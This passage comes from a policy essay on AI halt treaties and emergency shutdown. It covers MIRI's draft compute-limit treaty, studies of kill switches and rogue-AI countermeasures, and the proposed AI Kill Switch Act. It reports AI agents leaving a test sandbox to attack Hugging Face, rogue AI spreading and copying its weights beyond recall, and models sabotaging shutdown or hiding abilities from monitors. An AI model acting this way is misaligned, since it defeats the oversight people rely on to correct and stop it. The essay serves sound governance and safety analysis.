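The switch also adds risks. A government might abuse it for authoritarian ends, enforcement might start a war, and a halt would delay useful things such as new medicines. Suppose these harms together are as bad as a 0.3-point chance of existential catastrophe, and the switch removes a quarter of the original risk. It is then worth building if that risk is 4%, because it removes one percentage point, but not if the risk is 0.4%, because it removes only 0.1. Two governments that disagree only about the probability of catastrophe could therefore make opposite decisions.

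Some of the switch's drawbacks arise only if somebody uses it. If there is a one-in-five chance that a halt will prove necessary, a government deciding whether to build the switch should count only a fifth of the losses a halt would cause. Building the switch first therefore carries much smaller expected losses than halting now. This discount does not apply to the risk of abuse, which begins as soon as the switch exists.

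Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the danger. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong reason to look for a remedy, but it does not show that their remedy would remove enough of the risk. That depends on how it is designed.

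### The draft treaty of November 2025

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has fifteen articles. They describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would check compliance and update the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members would stop selling AI chips to non-members.

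The treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the treaty, since many are already in circulation. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

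Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting the number of operations used in training (FLOP) instead, because inspectors can measure it.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

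Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty would give countries 120 days to gather all the clusters it covers, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

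Inspectors at a declared facility could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let chatbots keep answering questions but prevent large-scale training. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

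A member that suspected cheating in another country could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To reduce this problem, Scher and colleagues would have both countries keep using their own intelligence services and would let whistleblowers and their families claim asylum abroad. A veto would also look suspicious.

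Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, including in countries that had never signed. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still use force if it resumed the banned work.

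Scher and colleagues expect countries to adopt all this in stages. In MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They then notify each other of major training runs and jointly test inspection methods before agreeing on binding limits.

### What sixteen chips could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, and perhaps half that in sustained training. Sixteen of them therefore manage:

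16 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four years. Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume a less precise 8-bit format that doubles the speed.

The table compares sixteen chips with SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The calculation assumes 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, with every chip working on the same job.

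| Limit in the treaty | Sixteen H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: permission needed above this | 2 weeks | 13 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of older models | 5 months | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on new training | 4 years | 22 minutes |

Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore reach the lowest limit easily, but would need years to reach the highest. A large data centre could exceed every limit in less than half an hour, so monthly inspections would be useless there and monitoring would have to be continuous.

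### Why the treaty restricts research

The limits would work only for as long as a dangerous model needed a great deal of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After t years at this rate, it has fallen by a factor of 3ᵗ. A hundredfold fall takes:

t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A computation that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would then take 10²². Sixteen hidden chips could do it in two weeks instead of four years, and nobody would need permission.

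As algorithms improve, governments could lower the limit on unmonitored chips. To keep the same level of AI ability out of reach, they would have to cut the limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to search offices and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable even if it were possible, so they propose slowing algorithmic progress instead.

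Slower progress would only delay the problem. Even if better algorithms reduced the necessary compute by a factor of only 1.5 each year, it would fall a hundredfold in about eleven years, well before the end of a moratorium meant to last decades. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute sevenfold by itself.

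The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research in the banned categories. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could keep track of that many people. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. The restriction on research is essential to the treaty but is also one of the hardest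 parts to verify.

### How fast algorithms really improve

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, soon concluded that threefold was too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) examines how much compute was needed to match an earlier model's abilities. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold fall each year, and another gave 16-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. At 20-fold, the hundredfold fall takes about 18 months instead of four years.

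The method is fragile, with estimates of the yearly fall ranging from twofold to almost 30,000-fold depending on the level of ability. A critic objected that such a wide range made the result unreliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching up. Scher's and the critic's forecasts were also close. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in September 2025 that it had trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while the critic predicted 3 × 10²³. Sixteen H100s would need 15 years to train the original model, but only nine months to match its score at Scher's figure and 14 months at the critic's.

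Other estimates are lower or measure something different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the efficiency of initial training improves severalfold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a roughly threefold yearly improvement in the algorithms for running models, not training them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Small clusters would have benefited less, so the threefold rate may overstate what sixteen hidden chips could achieve.

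Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one but can't copy an ability that no model has yet. Scher's estimate is therefore a better guide to how quickly today's abilities will spread than to how soon a small cluster could produce a superintelligence. The spread of existing abilities also matters for the treaty, because models that can do AI research could help a secret project.

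### Whether the limits still fit in late 2026

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would still stop frontier development. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the newest models are moving further above the limit.

The limit on unmonitored chips is harder to maintain because computing power is getting cheaper. Epoch AI reports that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance every year. If that continues, the capacity of sixteen H100s, worth $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $68,000 by 2030 in constant dollars. Many more people could then afford a cluster just below the limit, or several that they might secretly connect.

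The most serious mismatch concerns existing models, which the treaty would let people keep running because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption is out of date now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research. A thousand copies of such a model could look for better algorithms without anyone starting a banned training run. The treaty forbids that research, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

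When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July, they kept the claim that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim was more plausible in November 2025. Negotiators could easily change the numbers, since the treaty includes a procedure for this. But a version for late 2026 would also need much stronger rules on running existing models.

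### Which parts are ready

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of 35 components that a halt might use. A high rating means that no technological hurdle remains, a medium rating means that the component still needs significant work, and a low rating means that it has no working prototype. The table shows how many components received each rating.

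| Readiness | Components | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting compute limits, protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium | 12 | Moving chips into declared data centres, securing model weights, defining banned research |
| Low | 8 | Chips that report their location, usage limits built into chips, monitoring of consumer computers |

The ratings do not account for politics. Spying on AI projects and verifiably shutting down chip factories both received high ratings, though either could cause an international crisis.

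Under the draft treaty, inspectors would make up for some of the missing technology by watching chips on site until the chips can securely report what they are doing. Scher and colleagues think that chips able to withstand covert tampering by a government need another two to five years of development. Refitting existing chips might take one or two years more. This supports MIRI's argument for starting early, since a government that wanted a less intrusive switch in 2030 would need to pay for the research now.

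### A ban on making chips, and *A Narrow Path*

Barnett and colleagues also consider a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. It could work if nobody has yet built enough chips to train a superintelligence. Advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states could use satellites and electricity data to check that the factories had closed, without inspecting anyone's code. As a last resort, one country might be able to impose the moratorium alone.

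The plan leaves existing chips alone, so it weakens with each year that factories keep making them. At the rate used above, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, about 24,000 times the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. If that is enough for a dangerous model, closing the factories would come too late. Barnett and colleagues say controls on existing chips and on research would help, but think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without them.

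*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for two decades. Governments would license AI development according to the compute involved, ban dangerous abilities such as self-improvement, and require developers to justify the safety of their systems. An international treaty would extend the prohibition worldwide. A fixed term is easier to explain to voters than MIRI's open-ended moratorium, but researchers may not have found a safe way to build superintelligence by the time the term expires.

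In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also disagrees with building the switch first and deciding later, and urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. An early prohibition would give companies and inspectors a clear rule and avoid the danger that leaders build a switch and then hesitate too long to use it. But governments could not verify a worldwide prohibition until they knew where the chips were and how they were being used, so Miotti's plan would need much of the same machinery as MIRI's.

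## Studies of how to stop an AI that has already spread

Governments would ideally call a halt before any AI escaped human control. If one had already escaped, they would need an emergency shutdown. The difficulty would depend mainly on how many machines the AI was running on and whether anyone knew where they were.

### Stopping an AI on known machines

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that stop a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, describes possible equivalents for AI. An AI system needs chips, a building, a network connection, software and permission to use other systems, and people could interrupt it at any of these levels. The owner of each level, who may not be the AI's developer, has the technical means to carry out an order.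 The action can be narrow or broad at each level; a data-centre operator, for example, can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

Companies have already built switches for the narrowest levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim.

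*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out escalating responses for the broader levels, ending with cutting off electricity. The first two rows of the table are based on MuleSoft's product. For the other rows, the paper is the source for who controls each level. The last column lists the likely side effects.

| What is stopped | Who controls it | What else stops |
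|---|---|---|
| One request, session or agent | The company using the agent | Little beyond that agent's task |
| A company's whole account | The company using the agents | All its other agents on that account |
| A model | Its developer | Every service that uses the model |
| A data centre | The data centre's operator | Other customers' work in the building |
| Network connections | Internet carriers, exchange points and data-centre operators | Other traffic on the same connections |
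| Electricity from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Homes and businesses on the same supply |

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures, each the responsibility of a different party. Officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, whom to contact, and how to check that the measure had worked.

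Cutting the power may not stop an AI that has spread. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Disconnecting a district could therefore cut power to homes while the AI kept running. Colgan and colleagues also found that US officials could not legally cut the power quickly.

They think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm builds a hacking agent on a licensed model and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals. It runs entirely in one known building, but the licence gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent or its machines, so somebody else has to stop it.

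Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen by September 2026. That fits the attacks of that summer, which the organisations running the models could still stop. Local measures are less likely to be enough against an AI running in places that nobody has identified. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so an escaped AI could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those where developers could have trained it.

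### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Harm may continue even after a successful shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between stopping a component, such as one model, and stopping the process it is part of. They accept that switching off a model on known equipment is often practical and effective, but it ends the danger only if people notice in time, can reach all the components that matter, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard.

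Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a chain of hospitals, and the suppliers' software fills its orders automatically. If the system starts placing harmful orders, switching it off prevents new ones, but the suppliers will keep filling those they have already received. The hospitals will still need medicines, and may no longer employ anyone who knows how to order them by hand.

Such dependence can make a working kill switch useless, because an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but be unable to manage without that system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and rehearsed transitions. A fallback helps only if it does not share the original system's fault. For example, a second copy of the same model would keep the hospitals supplied, but it might place the same harmful orders.

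People usually have to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act, and harm can spread during each step. Automatic limits can save time by interrupting a system before anyone fully understands what is wrong, but they also cause some false alarms.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can locate the process, observe it, act with authority and isolate its parts, how much they depend on it, and whether they have an independent fallback. They do not measure these factors or say how to weigh them, so the list is useful for finding gaps in a plan but cannot show how likely a shutdown is to succeed.

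### Vermeer's three last resorts

A rogue AI is one that runs and acts against the will of those responsible for it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent against the rogue one. He looked for measures that could have global reach and that the United States could, in theory, carry out alone and at short notice.

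A nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Few other measures would let one country affect computers over such a large area so quickly, but nobody knows how many computers would fail. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how many would fail without setting off a real pulse.

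The pulse would cause enormous collateral harm. It might damage the power grid more than the computers, and people would lose electricity and communications just when they needed them to fight the AI. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake these for the start of a war and retaliate. He doubts that all the conditions for success could be met and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew which data centres the AI was using, cutting power to those centres would probably be better.

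An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and its copies from working together. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and armed forces. The internet has few central points, and most of the largest networks that carry its traffic are probably based outside the United States.

Vermeer thinks an easier target is the internet's address directory, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Of the twelve organisations that run its top level, nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might not hinder a capable AI very much. Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables.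 Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect it completely and quickly enough to help. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

The remaining option is to use AI against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds of program for this. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. Either would do less direct damage than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown, but people could lose control of it too. Tight restrictions might leave a hunter/killer too weak to win, but without them it might become a second rogue AI. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could take over.

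Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. They are somewhat less speculative a year later. They require an advanced ability to break into computers, which GPT-6.2 Astra showed when it compromised the British government's hardest simulated network. But they also require reliable human control, and that looks no easier to achieve after the attacks of 2026.

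The three measures could be combined, with AI tools attacking the rogue AI, an internet shutdown limiting its spread, and the pulse kept as a last resort. Vermeer thinks even this combination might not be enough. He bases his conclusions on published engineering studies and his own judgement, because nobody can test the measures by experiment.

Vermeer's findings also apply only to what one country could do alone in a hurry. Foreign networks and nuclear retaliation would be smaller obstacles if governments had agreed on a plan beforehand. He therefore recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. His paper is a good argument against relying on improvised last resorts, but he did not assess how well a prepared international shutdown would work.

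### When a shutdown would be worse than the AI

Few incidents would justify measures this extreme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. It also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against human control, from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. The table gives examples from this scheme.

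| Class | Scale of the response | Adversarial incident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, human approval of key steps |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cutting off networks and computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

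Under this scheme, the attacks of 2026 would have required Class 0 at most. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in many more than two or three.

He recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Governments could introduce similar devices for AI now with fairly little political difficulty. For an adversarial AI, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until responders confirm that the threat is gone.

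Responders could find it difficult to tell an adversarial AI from an accident during a crisis, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to do it. If they mistook an adversarial AI for an accident, they might reset the circuit breaker and let the AI continue.

He would use a class of response only if the damage from the AI were at least roughly as great as the damage from the response. A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose its power over its future. He would also normally require extremely high confidence that the threat was real.

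How much confidence is enough also depends on whether the shutdown would work. Suppose an AI will kill all eight billion people with probability p unless somebody stops it. A shutdown has a chance q of stopping it, but kills one billion people even if humanity survives. The expected deaths, in billions, are:

no shutdown: 8p

shutdown: 8p(1 − q) + 1 × [1 − p(1 − q)]

If the shutdown has a 10% chance of working, it saves lives on average only when p is above about 59%. If it has a 50% chance, the threshold falls to about 22%. These figures are invented and count only people alive today. Anyone who also counted future generations would accept a shutdown at a lower p. Still, the figures show why doubts about Vermeer's options matter, because a measure that is unlikely to work is hard to justify even when the threat is probably real.

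Governments can also lower the threshold by making a shutdown less deadly. If stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power for essential services, cut the deaths from one billion to 100 million, a shutdown with only a 10% chance of working would be worthwhile once p passed about 11%. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation "resilience" and considers it politically easier than slowing AI development. It would also help in other disasters, and it might deter an AI that was considering seizing power, depending on how the AI reasoned.

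His scheme does not cover incidents after which people could never regain control. He hopes to make these rarer by preparing defences that rely on physical and mathematical limits. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical switches that no software can override. He draws on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which argues that a superintelligence would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

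This is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a superintelligence as all-powerful, but a weaker one to Yampolskiy, whose argument requires a superintelligence only to find a weakness that people have missed, not to break the laws of physics. Defences of this kind leave fewer weaknesses to find. However, many of them would protect people only if countries adopted them widely before an incident, and a superintelligence might still persuade someone to let it through.

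### Why nobody can recall copied weights

A developer cannot recall a copy of its model from somebody else's computer, just as it cannot recall an open-weight model. This is true whether the copy came from a thief, a licensed customer or the AI itself. In Colgan and colleagues' ladder, shutting down the model may fail for this reason.

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which prevents the AI from acting freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials restored power and networks before finding every usable copy, the AI could restart, and they would have to contain it again with fewer emergency supplies and a less patient public.

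Finding every copy is much harder than finding most of them. If searchers have a probability s of finding each of n copies, and the searches are independent, then:

probability of finding every copy = sⁿ

If searchers had a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would have about a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies and about one chance in 23,000 of finding all of 1,000. In real searches the chances are linked, because a method that finds one copy may reveal many others, or may miss every copy of a certain kind. Either way, searchers could rarely be sure that they had found every copy.

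Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure way to neutralise the threat is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had already come close to ending humanity.

A stored copy of an AI does nothing until it has suitable chips to run on. The controls that Barnett and colleagues list for a halt, such as kill switches on data-centre chips, could therefore help after an escape too, but they would have to cover small clusters. An H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold a one-terabyte model, or about 500 billion weights. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared, a limit meant mainly to prevent training.

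One copy on thirteen chips could do far less than thousands of copies in a large data centre, so confining an AI to small clusters would still greatly reduce the danger. But Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. It is therefore best to prevent the weights from being copied in the first place, by guarding the servers where they are stored.

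### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All these plans assume that officials know they are dealing with a rogue AI. RAND explored what might happen if they did not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Seventeen current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere played the president's most senior national security advisers in two-hour meetings.

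At the start, they learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

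The discussion centred on who was responsible, because the answer determined whether the United States should mobilise against China or work closely with it, and it could hardly do both at once. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading.

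Smith and colleagues deliberately made this hard by withholding the attacker's identity in the first half of the exercise, but the difficulty is realistic. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026. The company was cooperative and in the same country, and nobody had died. A government that suspected a foreign rival might not wait five days, or believe the rival's denial.

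Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to set up a private channel to the Chinese government, before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI.

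They were much less sure how to fight the AI once they knew what it was. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the agents had already spread so far. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the runs, they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

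The exercise cannot show whether any of these responses would work, because its designers decided how far the AI had spread and what it did next. It is better evidence of what officials would lack. Participants did not know which systems they could shut down separately, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what harm that would do. They wanted a detailed plan in advance, including how to reach the companies that make and run the equipment, some of which are abroad. The plan would also have to settle who may order a shutdown, which systems it would cover, and when it would be allowed. Frazier (2026) considers these questions dangerously unclear in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*.

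## Laws and bills on emergency shutdown

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control law to effectively shut down two frontier AI models worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

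One government can therefore stop a commercial service everywhere if it has authority over the company and the company obeys. But the order restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic still had the weights, and by late July the British government's testers were running one of the two models, Mythos 5.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July to give the government a more clearly defined power. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

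The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three tests. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at U.S. cloud prices. It must offer that technology to third parties through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

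Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

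A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

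None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

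A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine would ruin the smallest companies covered, which earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology. But the owner of a product that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, might lose less by paying the fine than by switching the product off. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which may worry a large company more than the fine.

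The $100 million test sets a high bar. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the sustained training speed assumed earlier. That is 90 times the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs. The bar also rises as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices follow Epoch AI's trend for chips, $100 million will buy about seven times as much computation in five years. The department could correct for this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

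The bill is not law, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, which strengthens his position. But the bill would need the signature of President Trump, who dismisses existential fears about AI, unless Congress overrode his veto.

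### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the OpenAI incident and the export order. Whether it does so for the OpenAI incident depends on what "structured testing" means.

OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was structured testing, because the agents were working on a hacking exercise it had set. The government could reply that anything the agents did outside the sandbox was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were neither controlled by OpenAI nor simulated. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case.

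The government's reading fits the sponsors' purpose better. Under OpenAI's reading, the bill would also exclude the Claude incidents and the British government's exercise, and therefore nearly every confirmed attack of 2026. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence saying that an incident counts once it affects anyone outside the test.

Even if the government's reading is correct, an emergency order would probably have come too late to help. OpenAI had begun stopping the tests before it knew its models had attacked Hugging Face, so officials would not have known which company to send the order to.

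The duty to report might have been more useful. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May. If that had counted as a covered incident, the company would have had to report it to the government by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the deadline had instead been counted from the alarm of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the attack began.

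Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that one of the models involved was also unreleased. This raises a separate question about which models the bill would cover.

### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold models far more powerful than those they sell. It is unclear whether a company that meets the bill's three tests through its public chatbot would also need a kill switch for a model it has never released.

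Read literally, the bill would extend a covered company's duties to every system it has that meets the $100 million threshold for computing power, whether or not third parties can use it. The company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology mentions only the computing power. Third-party access and revenue help determine which companies the bill covers.

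On a narrower reading, the duties apply only to the technology the company sells. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. Lieu's office likewise refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". But if each model is a separate technology, the bill would not cover one released in March 2027 until January 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026. Leading companies now replace their best models within months, so many would be out of date before the bill covered them.

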